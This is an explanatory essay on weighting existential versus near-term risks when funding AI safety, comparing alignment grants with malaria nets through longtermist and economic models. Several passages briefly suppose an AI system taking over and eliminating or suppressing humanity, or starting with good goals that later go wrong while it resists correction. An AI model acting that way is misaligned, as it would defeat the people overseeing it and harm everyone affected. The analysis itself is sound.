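# Weighting catastrophic and existential risks when prioritising AI safety funding

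## The funding decision and the ways a loss can be given weight

Weighting catastrophic and existential risks means deciding how much a very large loss that may never happen should count against smaller losses that are certain to happen. People who plan for rare disasters, from asteroid impacts to pandemics, all face this problem. It is especially hard for funders of artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The harm these funders most want to prevent has no precedent, and a grant can at most make it somewhat less likely.

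A funder with $100 million could give it to AI safety, to insecticide-treated nets that protect children from malaria, or to something else. At least one philanthropic organisation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), makes this choice on this scale. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the award as Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever. Coefficient Giving is also providing $212 million of a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

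### What AI safety funding pays for

Much of the money goes to technical research, and much of that research concerns alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems reliably act as people intend. In February 2026, the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced alignment grants to 60 projects in eight countries, from a fund of about £27 million (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Such grants largely pay for people and computing power. In *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution invited applications from theorists, experimental researchers, engineers and operations staff, and expected to need more computing power later.

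Funders also pay for evaluation, or testing what AI systems can do and how they behave. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a SecureBio project to test whether AI agents can do tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Policy work overlaps with evaluation. Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026, partly because it judged that regulators had the authority to test the most advanced models but lacked the means to test for the right risks. Most grants in the field are far smaller than $100 million. EA Funds' description of the *Transformative AI Fund* gives a typical range of $10,000 to $150,000. A programme of that size would therefore be either one large institution or a portfolio of hundreds of projects.

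Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* sorts the dangers by cause into misuse, loss of control and drastic societal change. The weight of a loss, though, depends less on its cause than on what remains afterwards. If a terrorist group used an AI system to design a pathogen, the outbreak might kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave survivors who could rebuild. That would be a global catastrophe, an event that kills or harms a large share of humanity but allows recovery. An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had.

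The second half of that definition follows one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2002. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) stressed that the term covers more than extinction, and includes futures in which civilisation survives and reaches advanced technology but goes wrong in a way that nobody could feasibly put right later. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, describe two ways in which AI could bring such a future about. An AI system far more capable than people might take over and eliminate or permanently suppress them. Alternatively, an authoritarian ruler might use such a system to dominate the world, put down opposition with AI police and soldiers, and leave power to an AI successor with the same goals.

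Neither future would necessarily be empty. More resources and more workers help with almost any goal, so an AI-run civilisation might contain enormous numbers of minds, human or digital, with lives that go well or badly. A permanent tyranny would make future lives worse rather than prevent them, as extinction would. A funder who thinks it no loss if future people never exist can still care a great deal about their misery if they do, and so may rank these two catastrophes very differently from a funder who also regrets the lives that extinction would prevent.

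### The value of the next dollar

The usual starting point for comparing grants is expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. For a grant whose only effect is to make one catastrophe less likely, the sum reduces to a single product:

value per dollar = fall in probability per dollar × size of the loss

The fall in probability is empirical, however hard it is to estimate. The size of the loss is partly empirical, such as how many people would die, and partly moral. Bostrom divides it into scope (the number of people at risk) and severity (how badly the event would affect each of them). Disputes about extra weight are about the size of the loss.

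The example grant is a hypothetical $100 million AI safety programme that lowers the probability of human extinction this century by one in a million. The figure is based on Greaves and MacAskill, who assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse over the coming century, and estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of such cases. One per cent of 0.1% is one in 100,000, so at the same rate a tenth of the money would reduce the risk by one in a million.

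For simplicity, the example assumes that the effect shrinks in proportion to the money and treats the whole reduction in risk as a reduction in extinction risk, although Greaves and MacAskill's figure also covers futures in which minds survive. They regard their assumptions as highly conservative, because the expert judgements they cite tend to put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%. But they concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety spending achieves. One in a million is therefore a cautious guess rather than a measured minimum, and a real programme might reduce the risk by much less or not at all.

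The figures for nets are better supported. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in the September 2025 version of *Our Top Charities*, puts the cost of saving a life with nets at $5,500, averaged over its funding from 2022 to 2024. At that price, $100 million saves about 18,000 lives. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes the grant for the Democratic Republic of the Congo as $276 million to avert about 67,000 deaths, or roughly $4,100 each. At that price, $100 million would save about 24,000 lives. A round figure of $5,000 a life lies between these estimates and gives 20,000 lives.

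GiveWell's number also comes from a model. The cost-effectiveness of the Congo grant varies by a factor of about four between the 25th and 75th percentiles of GiveWell's sensitivity analysis, and GiveWell is unsure how other funders will react to such a large grant. It can check its predictions against surveys of child mortality after earlier net campaigns, and it reports that they were broadly right, but nobody can run a comparable check on a programme to prevent extinction.

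On expected value, the example grant beats the nets only if extinction would be worse than 20 billion deaths of the kind that nets prevent. That threshold is the 20,000 lives the nets would save divided by the one-in-a-million reduction in risk from the grant. Using GiveWell's two cost figures instead of the round one gives a range of about 18 to 24 billion. Roughly eight billion people are alive, so a plain count of the living is below the threshold. For the grant to come out ahead, either something else must add to the badness of extinction, or the grant must remove more risk than one in a million. A programme ten times as effective would need a loss equivalent to only 2 billion deaths. Lives are also a rough unit here, since malaria mostly kills children under five, who lose more years than an average victim of extinction would.

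Funders seldom estimate the two factors of the formula directly. Many use a scheme of three criteria, which Coefficient Giving, in *Cause Selection*, calls importance, neglectedness and tractability: how much good a major success would do, how little attention the problem gets from others, and whether a funder has clear ways to make progress. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, turned these into quantities that multiply together, using the names scale and solvability for importance and tractability:

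- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. Suppose the world already spends $1 billion on preventing AI catastrophe. The example grant raises that by 10% and removes a thousandth of Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% risk. If the world already spent $2 billion, the same grant would raise spending by only 5%, so neglectedness would halve. But if the grant still removed a thousandth of the risk, tractability would double and the product would stay the same.

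So neglectedness matters only because returns diminish, as earlier funders take the best opportunities and later money buys less. A funder needs to know marginal cost-effectiveness, the good done by the next dollar, rather than the average good done by dollars already spent. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, in which case the next dollar does half as much good in a field that has already received twice the money. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to their argument. When they wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it was spending under $30 million a year on it. The single grant to Resolution is more than five times that, which is a reason to treat their 2021 rate as dated, although the opportunities may have grown too. GiveWell also makes a marginal adjustment for malaria. Of the 92 million nets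 in the Congo grant, it credits the money with only the 46 million that would not otherwise reach anyone.

The scheme also shows how easily an arithmetical step can include a moral weight. 80,000 Hours compares different sorts of problem using a table of equivalents, in which cutting the risk of extinction by 0.0001%, the effect of the example grant, ranks equal to saving 100,000 years of healthy life every year. Elsewhere on the page, 80,000 Hours counts 50 healthy years per life, so this is about 2,000 lives a year, and the grant would overtake the nets after a decade of such savings. 80,000 Hours describes the trade-offs as extremely uncertain, highly sensitive to value judgements and not fully up to date. Readers cannot tell from the table whether the exchange rate reflects the number of future people, the size of the disaster, its permanence or something else.

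### Four meanings of extra weight

People who argue that extinction deserves "extra weight" can mean at least four things, and a bit of notation helps to keep them apart. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Lifetime welfare is how well the whole life goes, with zero for a life neither good nor bad. Let *h* be the welfare that one person loses in a catastrophe. A plain count of the damage adds up *h* over everyone affected. A more general formula for the size of the loss is

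loss = *f*(sum of *w* × *h* over everyone who counts) + *R*

where *w* is a weight attached to each person, *f* is a rule for turning the total harm into badness, and *R* is an added charge for losses that nobody can undo. In the plain count *w* is 1, *f* leaves the total unchanged and *R* is zero. Each meaning of extra weight changes a different part.

One way to give a loss more weight is to count more people. Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was far greater. If only the living count, most people are right, because with eight billion alive the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. Parfit's answer follows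 if everyone who would have lived later also counts, even with each person weighted equally. This reasoning leads to longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define roughly as the view that making the far future go better is one of the main moral tasks facing people today. Estimates of the number of future people start at 100 trillion, so counting them makes the 20 billion threshold easy to pass.

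A different proposal keeps the same list of people but makes badness rise faster than the number of victims, by choosing an *f* that curves upwards. Suppose each person in a town of one million has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying this year. If the risks are independent, about a thousand people will die. If they are perfectly linked, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies and a 0.1% chance that everybody does. The expected number of deaths is a thousand in both cases. Catastrophe aversion is the view that one event that kills many people is worse than separate events that kill the same number in total. Someone who holds this view will pay more to protect the town from the linked risk than from the independent ones.

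The town also illustrates a distinction used throughout the subject, between judging a policy ex ante, by people's prospects before the outcome is known, and judging it ex post, by the outcomes that may result. The two versions of the town are identical ex ante, because every resident faces the same one-in-a-thousand risk in both, and differ only ex post. The nets and the example grant differ in a similar way. A net gives each child a somewhat better chance of living, and over millions of children those chances add up to a fairly predictable number of survivors. The example grant gives everyone alive a very slightly better chance, but everyone's survival depends on the same event, so the grant has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everybody and otherwise makes no difference.

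Catastrophe aversion is the claim that a disaster's scale makes it worse even after all the harm has been counted. It is easy to mistake ordinary harm for this. If a very large disaster also destroys hospitals and food supplies, its survivors suffer more per person than survivors of a small one, but a plain count already includes that suffering.

Adding a premium for irreversibility, the term *R*, risks counting the same loss twice. Extinction is permanent, but a funder who has already counted every future life has included most of the loss that comes from permanence, so a separate premium needs its own justification. Bostrom gives one when he argues that present people may be badly confused about what is valuable, so keeping the ability to learn and change course has a value of its own. He also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who held that people owe some loyalty to the human future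 as a shared project. Adams's reason does not depend on how many people would live in that future, so it would let someone who counts only the living agree with Parfit about the two wars, though for a very different reason.

Finally, the weight *w* can depend on how badly off a person is. Prioritarianism is the view that a given benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. This weighting need not favour preventing large disasters. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly small children in sub-Saharan Africa, and a child who dies at three has had very little lifetime welfare. Giving such a child more weight strengthens the case for bed nets. It could also strengthen the case for preventing a permanent tyranny, if the people under it would be worse off than anyone alive today.

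The formula can attach weight to individuals and to totals, but it cannot represent the view that inequality between people is bad in itself, or the view that a funder should compare what each person stands to lose without adding up the losses.

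## Counting every future life equally

Total utilitarianism is the view that an outcome is as good as the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare, whenever they live. On this view, someone born in the year 5000 matters as much as a child alive today. A total utilitarian can therefore favour AI safety without a special theory of disasters. The case depends on how many people may live after this century and whether a grant made now can affect them.

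### The people who would come later

In the concluding chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit claimed that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people. He argued that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion. If civilisation's whole possible history took one day, everything up to now would take less than a second. The survivors of the 99% war could in time resume that history.

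Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, following the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, would regret the loss of future happiness. Other people, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, would regret the loss of what later centuries would have achieved. Only the utilitarian version gives a funder a number of lives to compare with those the nets would save, and longtermist calculations mostly build on it.

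Counting every future life equally also changes how a funder should assess catastrophes that leave survivors. Suppose 100 trillion people would otherwise live in the future. A war that killed 99% of people today would cause 7.92 billion deaths, less than 0.01% of that number. But if the war also left a 1% chance that the survivors never recovered, the expected loss of future people would be a trillion, more than a hundred times the immediate deaths. A total utilitarian would therefore judge a global catastrophe mainly by its chance of becoming an existential one.

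Bostrom turned the size of the future into a rule for setting priorities. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which argues against the rule, traces it to his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". There he advised risk-neutral total utilitarians to make existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later restated this as a rule of thumb called maxipok: when pursuing the impartial good, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. If civilisation could last a billion years at a steady size, starting it ten million years late would lose 1% of it, the same loss as from a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of early extinction. Efforts to speed up progress therefore seem far less valuable than efforts to make it safe.

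### From the size of the future to lives per dollar

Greaves and MacAskill compare the cost-effectiveness of different options rather than laying down a rule. They take bed nets, at about $4,000 per life saved, or 0.025 lives per $100, as a rough upper bound on the good that money can do in the near term. They then look for an option whose benefits more than a century or so from now are much larger per $100. They don't have to find the best such option, because if even a mediocre one beats bed nets by a wide margin, the best option overall must get most of its value from the far future.

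Greaves and MacAskill estimate the number of future people by multiplying how long humanity might last by how many people might live in each century. Humanity's age suggests it would last at least another 87,000 years if it faced only natural hazards, and mammal species typically last between half a million and six million years. Ten billion lives a century for a million years comes to 100 trillion (10¹⁴). They call this their restricted estimate, and in it they give no credence to people settling space or to conscious digital minds.

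Their larger estimates are averages across possible futures, so a small chance of a vast population can raise them greatly. A 50% chance that nobody lives in the future only halves the expected number of people, while a 1% chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years multiplies it by a hundred. A civilisation spread across the solar system might contain 10²⁷ lives, so even a one-in-a-billion credence in that scenario yields their low estimate of 10¹⁸. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, and they think any reasonable figure would be at least that high. They include the two smaller estimates because they share the worry that the case might otherwise rest on tiny credences in speculative scenarios.

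If a funder's influence fades after a few decades, the size of the future beyond that point adds nothing to the value of its grants. Greaves and MacAskill call this worry the washing-out hypothesis, and accept that it is true of many decisions. They respond with the idea of a persistent state, which is a condition of the world that, once reached, can be expected to last for an extremely long time. If the world might soon settle into one of two such states, one much better than the other, then an action that makes the better one more likely has a benefit that lasts as long as the states do.

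Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Greaves and MacAskill also count humanity's continued existence as a persistent state, because they expect humanity to last a very long time if it survives its present dangers. That premise is more open to doubt, and the philosopher David Thorstad's models of later risk are directly relevant to it.

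If AI poses a 0.1% risk and $1 billion removes 1% of it, as the example grant assumes, each $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion. Multiplying by the three population estimates gives one trillion, one million or 100 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill also worked through asteroids and pandemics, and comparing the three risks shows how much their argument depends on AI.

| Expected lives per $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
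|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, nets easily beat asteroid detection and narrowly beat pandemic preparedness, at least in the broad and expensive form costed here. Only AI safety beats nets, by a factor of 4,000. But the evidence for AI is also the weakest, because both of its percentages are judgements, whereas astronomers can count the asteroids they have found.

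Greaves and MacAskill describe assumptions under which the AI case would fail. If the risk were only 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of it, the restricted estimate would be 0.001 lives per $100, well below the figure for nets. They consider that combination unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree.

On the restricted estimate, the example grant is worth one millionth of 100 trillion lives, or 100 million lives for $100 million. That is $1 per life, while the same money spent on nets saves about 20,000 lives. The grant would still match the nets if it were 5,000 times less effective, lowering the risk by one in five billion. On the low estimate, it is worth a trillion lives. These figures are averages over possible outcomes. The grant will almost certainly make no difference, and some philosophers object to basing decisions on such small probabilities. Most of the lives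 counted also belong to people who would otherwise never exist, so "saving" them means making their existence possible rather than preventing their deaths.

### Where the weight comes from

This calculation adds up the harm to everyone who will ever live, without giving catastrophes any extra weight. A total utilitarian would be indifferent between the example grant and a health programme that added 100 million equally good lives one at a time for the same $100 million. Extinction looks so much worse than other disasters because people alive today make up fewer than one in 10,000 of those it would harm.

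Greaves and MacAskill think that aversion to risk strengthens their case, and that it still holds if a funder gives priority to the worse off, at least when the funder applies that priority to final outcomes. But they describe a zero rate of pure time preference, which means not discounting welfare merely because it comes later, as nearly essential to their case.

Even a small discount on future lives can cancel the example grant's advantage of several thousandfold over nets. Suppose a funder counts each year's lives for 1% less than those of the year before. The restricted estimate assumes about 100 million lives a year, which at that discount add up to the equivalent of only about 10 billion lives today, however long humanity lasts. Adding the eight billion people now alive gives 18 billion, just short of the 20 billion at which the grant overtakes nets.

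Most moral philosophers reject discounting lives by date of birth, which they consider no reason to care less about somebody. Economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of economists who study discounting in which 38% agreed with a zero rate. The chance that future people will never exist is a separate issue, which expected value calculations already account for through the probabilities.

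The calculation also assumes that future lives will on average be well worth living, and it applies to the next dollar spent rather than to every dollar. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) distinguish a minimal version of the view from an expansive one, and the standard argument supports only the minimal version. On that version, philanthropists and some policymakers should direct significantly more money to risks from technologies such as AI, which might require less than 2% of world output. The standard argument doesn't establish how fast returns would fall if spending went far beyond that. This gap matters little to a funder with $100 million, but it weakens the objection that counting future lives obliges the present generation to give up most of what it has.

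### Futures that contain people either way

The case so far rests on the premise that it is a great loss if happy people never come into existence, which many people don't accept. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and if humanity goes extinct, there are no future people for whom that is worse. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the far-future case for preventing extinction may depend on rejecting this view, but they think the case for AI safety depends much less on rejecting it.

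The world could still be populated after an AI takeover or under an entrenched tyranny. An AI system in charge of society could monitor everything, copy itself without limit and never age, so its rule might last as long as civilisation. The different possible regimes are therefore persistent states.

If a permanent regime left 100 trillion future people with half the lifetime welfare they would otherwise have, the loss would be equivalent to 50 trillion good lives. A funder can regret that loss without believing that creating happy people is good. The same reasoning applies to pessimists who expect humanity's future to be bad on balance. They would see no benefit in preventing extinction, but plenty in making a bad future less bad.

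Different regimes would lead to different people being born, so hardly anyone in the bad future would be worse off than they would have been in the good one. Greaves and MacAskill answer that only "narrow" person-affecting views treat two futures as incomparable because they contain different people, and they find such views implausible for that reason. A "wide" view, which matches people across the two populations and compares their welfare pair by pair, would tend to agree with total utilitarianism about these AI catastrophes. Where the future population consists mainly of AI systems, this answer also depends on the assumption that such systems can have welfare that matters morally.

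None of this strengthens the case for the example grant, which by assumption reduces only the risk of extinction. A real AI safety programme would probably reduce both kinds of risk, and we may not need to know the split precisely. Suppose only a tenth of the risk that Greaves and MacAskill count comes from populated futures that are as much worse than the alternatives as they assume. The restricted estimate would still be 10 lives per $100, 400 times their figure for nets.

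### Survival and the quality of the future

If a funder can affect how well a populated future goes, survival may be too narrow a goal even for someone who counts every future life. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes this point against Bostrom's rule with an imaginary case in which small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all later times.

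The paper divides the effect of any action into two parts:

change in expected value = (*P*ₓ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*₀)

Here *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, *x* marks the action, and 0 marks a baseline in which the resources are wasted. Suppose the future without a world government is worth 100 if humanity survives. The government then adds 1 by making survival certain and subtracts 5 by making the future worse, for a net loss of 4. A funder following Bostrom's rule would still support the government.

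In his defence, Bostrom suggested that likely futures divide rather sharply into very good and very bad ones, and that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually move towards the best course. If so, improving an already good future achieves little, because it would become excellent anyway. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons to doubt this. An immortal dictator might never learn what is valuable, might not care, or might deliberately avoid arguments that could change his mind. Different groups might also divide up space and use their shares very differently, so the future as a whole could end up anywhere between worthless and superb.

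Another defence of the rule is that goodness has a ceiling, which a free, peaceful and happy society of 100 billion people would nearly reach. This idea is attractive, but it gives little reason to put survival first, because badness doesn't seem to have a matching floor. Ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad. If goodness has a low ceiling and badness has no floor, even a minuscule chance of a hellish future could make survival bad in expectation.

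The claim that only extinction has permanent effects doesn't help an AI funder either. An AI system that killed or displaced humanity would carry on a civilisation of human origin, so a funder who cared only about such a civilisation continuing would have little reason to pay for alignment research. The paper itself holds that values, institutions and shares of territory in space could all become permanent this century, and that some such lock-in is at least as likely as extinction.

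In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives an example using figures he describes as close to his own views. He assumes an 80% chance of avoiding a future of roughly zero value, and that a future that avoids this is on average 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would gain 2% of the best feasible value, because it would add 20 percentage points of probability to a future worth 10%. Leaving the risk unchanged but making every other future as good as possible would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising average quality from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing the risk.

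"Survival" has a broader meaning here than in the example grant. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a companion piece from the research organisation that published the series, counts any lock-in of a nearly worthless future as a failure to survive, including many AI takeovers. If the grant raised survival in that sense by one in a million, a rival $100 million programme would have to raise the average quality of the future from 10% to 10.0000125% to match it. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a programme has made such a small improvement.

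Forethought adds a reason to put a lower value on survival itself, because a world that a grant saves is likely to have been badly run. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely: a well-run one with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible future, and a badly run one with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average future is worth 10%. But if a grant averts a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the expected value of the future it saved is only 1.9%. A funder who multiplied the fall in risk by the average value of the future would overestimate the benefit about fivefold. The figures are invented, and Forethought admits that the correlation between risk and the value of the future could run the other way, but the same adjustment would apply to Greaves and MacAskill's calculation.

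The argument's weak point is that we may not know how to improve the distant future. Forethought guesses that the problem of poor-quality futures is around 100 times larger than that of survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Taken literally, those guesses would put work on quality far ahead of work on survival. Forethought claims only that work on quality is at least comparable in priority, and MacAskill gives tractability as the reason he isn't confident of more. Stockpiling protective equipment or doing alignment research doesn't require international agreement, but setting rules for dividing up space or for the rights of digital minds probably does. Research on improving the quality of the future may also take years to produce results, and advanced AI could arrive first. Forethought's main reason for optimism is that work on AI takeover looked just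 as hopeless a decade ago.

Some people doubt that a funder has to choose between making the future more likely and making it better. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, had debated the question a few months before the series appeared. One contributor to *Existential choices debate week* thought that work that only improves the future had less leverage than work that also makes it more likely. Another user, jackva, went further in *jackva's quick takes*, objecting that few interventions fall predictably on one side or the other. The objection has some force for AI safety, where research into making systems follow their intended goals may both prevent a takeover and shape the future that follows. It has less force for a project to stop a small group from using obedient AI systems to seize power, because better control of the systems could make that danger worse.

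## Counting only the people alive now

A funder who sees no loss in future generations never existing can still want to prevent extinction, because it would kill everyone now alive. That is about 8.2 billion people, so the example grant saves 8,200 lives in expectation, at about $12,200 each. Spending the same money on nets saves 20,000 lives, about 2.4 times as many, so nets are the better choice on this view.

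The grant and the nets are much closer in value than when every future life counts, and modest changes in the assumptions could reverse the result. The grant would match the nets if it lowered extinction risk by 2.4 in a million instead of one in a million. Reducing the risk of smaller disasters could also make up the difference. For a funder who counts only the living, a catastrophe that kills five billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild is about 60% as bad as extinction. If the grant also cut the chance of such a disaster by 2.4 in a million, it would save another 12,000 people and do slightly better than the nets.

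Timing weakens the case for the grant. The figure of 8,200 holds only if the catastrophe would come soon, but the grant covers the whole century, and most people alive today will have died of other causes by 2090.

Some economists and philosophers nevertheless argue that reducing AI risk is worth enormous sums even if only people alive now count. They base this on what people will pay for their own safety, which is far more than a charity needs to save a life.

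### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and governments use it to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. It reflects how much money people would trade for small changes in risk, not the price they put on their own lives, and hardly any of them would accept certain death for $10 million.

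Some researchers estimate the rate by asking people what they would pay. Others study what people do, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or how much extra pay they get for dangerous work. United States agencies rely mainly on wage data. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, in a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

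### How much Jones's model would spend

The most detailed attempt to apply this to AI is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. It begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) as they cut back economic activity to avoid it. Jones takes this as evidence that people will pay a lot to avoid a risk of that size, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

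He then assumes a 1% risk of death from AI and values each life at $10 million. Multiplying them gives a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). People could afford this only because the payment protects all their remaining years, perhaps 40 or more, and they could spread the cost over time. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, the cost is roughly 5–10% of income a year.

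This is what it would be worth to remove the risk entirely. How much to spend also depends on what the spending achieves, so Jones builds a model in which a typical person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and safety *x*:

maximise *u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now and *δ*(*x*) is the risk of extinction, which falls as safety spending rises. *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life if extinction doesn't happen, and *β* discounts it because it comes later. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar consumed:

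*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk from one more dollar of safety spending, multiplied by the value of what the risk threatens. Multiplying both sides by *x*, dividing by *c* × *u*′(*c*), and writing *s* for the share of income that goes to safety gives

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

| Term | Meaning | Jones's cautious value |
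|---|---|---|
| *η*, effectiveness of spending | Percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1% | 0.01 |
| *δ*, risk | Probability of extinction | 1% over two decades |
| *v*, value of life relative to consumption | Value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 |

The last figure is $10 million divided by average American consumption of $56,000 a year. Multiplying the three figures gives about 1.8%, which is the best share of GDP to spend on safety. This result excludes the welfare of future generations, though a funder who cared about them could include it in *V*.

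Jones also solves a fuller version, in which the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and the danger comes after ten years. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With these values, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives results from 5.9%, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 23.2%, if the initial risk is 2%. Adding one future generation as large as the present one raises optimal spending to 29.5%.

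Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the baseline assumptions. If spending a whole year's GDP, or $85,000 a person, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, the reduction is worth only $25,000 a person at $10 million a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person for a reduction worth about $33,000. The model still produces the 15.8% figure because it appears to count the benefits of ten years of safety spending but the cost of only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of lost consumption reduces the best baseline amount to zero and the cautious figure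 from 1.8% to about 0.2%.

The case for large sums then depends on a higher risk or more effective spending. With Jones's other baseline values unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the median estimates in a survey of AI researchers he cites, the corrected optimum is again about 8% of GDP. Someone who accepts the surveyed researchers' estimates can therefore still accept his conclusion, but someone who thinks the risk is 1% needs reason to believe that spending is more effective than his baseline assumes.

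The example grant is assumed to be about 80 times as effective as the first $100 million in Jones's baseline, which would lower the risk by only about one in 80 million. Both assumptions can be true, since a field may have excellent uses for its first few billion dollars and poor ones for its next trillion. But a case for this grant isn't automatically a case for spending several per cent of national income.

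Jones has also proposed smaller figures. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion straightforward to justify. That claim can be checked without the model. At $10 million a life, the spending has to save 10,000 Americans in expectation, which means lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points. It is uncertain whether $100 billion of safety work would do that, but the target is much easier to meet than the one implied by 15.8% of GDP.

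### Paying to remove the whole risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach an even larger figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where "p(doom)" means the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. They ask what share of consumption a benevolent planner, choosing on behalf of humanity, would give up to replace a risky AI future with a safe one.

In one of their low-risk cases, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction as soon as it takes over. There is also a 1% chance that it starts with good goals but cannot be corrected when they go wrong, and causes extinction 50 years later. To remove both risks, the planner would give up from 12% to more than 98% of consumption every year, forever, depending on how fast AI makes the economy grow and how heavily the planner discounts the future.

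This is a price for complete safety and doesn't account for how much risk the money would actually remove, so it is an upper limit on spending rather than a budget. The calculation also adds up welfare over an endless future in which consumption grows by 5–40% a year, so most of what the planner is protecting is the great wealth of people who haven't been born. Someone who counted only people alive now would pay less, although the calculation doesn't show how much less.

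Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and cite an estimate that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. That estimate is now well out of date, as the grant to Resolution alone shows.

### The case for governments

Shulman and Thornley's approach is closer to what governments already do. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and propose a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of such a catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

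With fewer than nine billion people alive, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in the catastrophe. For a population of 330 million, the programme would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, these are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. They discount the benefit at 7% a year, the highest rate that federal guidance uses. This reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive in 2025.

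They consider those inputs deliberately harsh. If the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, which they think more likely, the benefits are more than five times the cost. Also valuing each life at $11.8 million and using a 3% discount rate raises the ratio to over 20.

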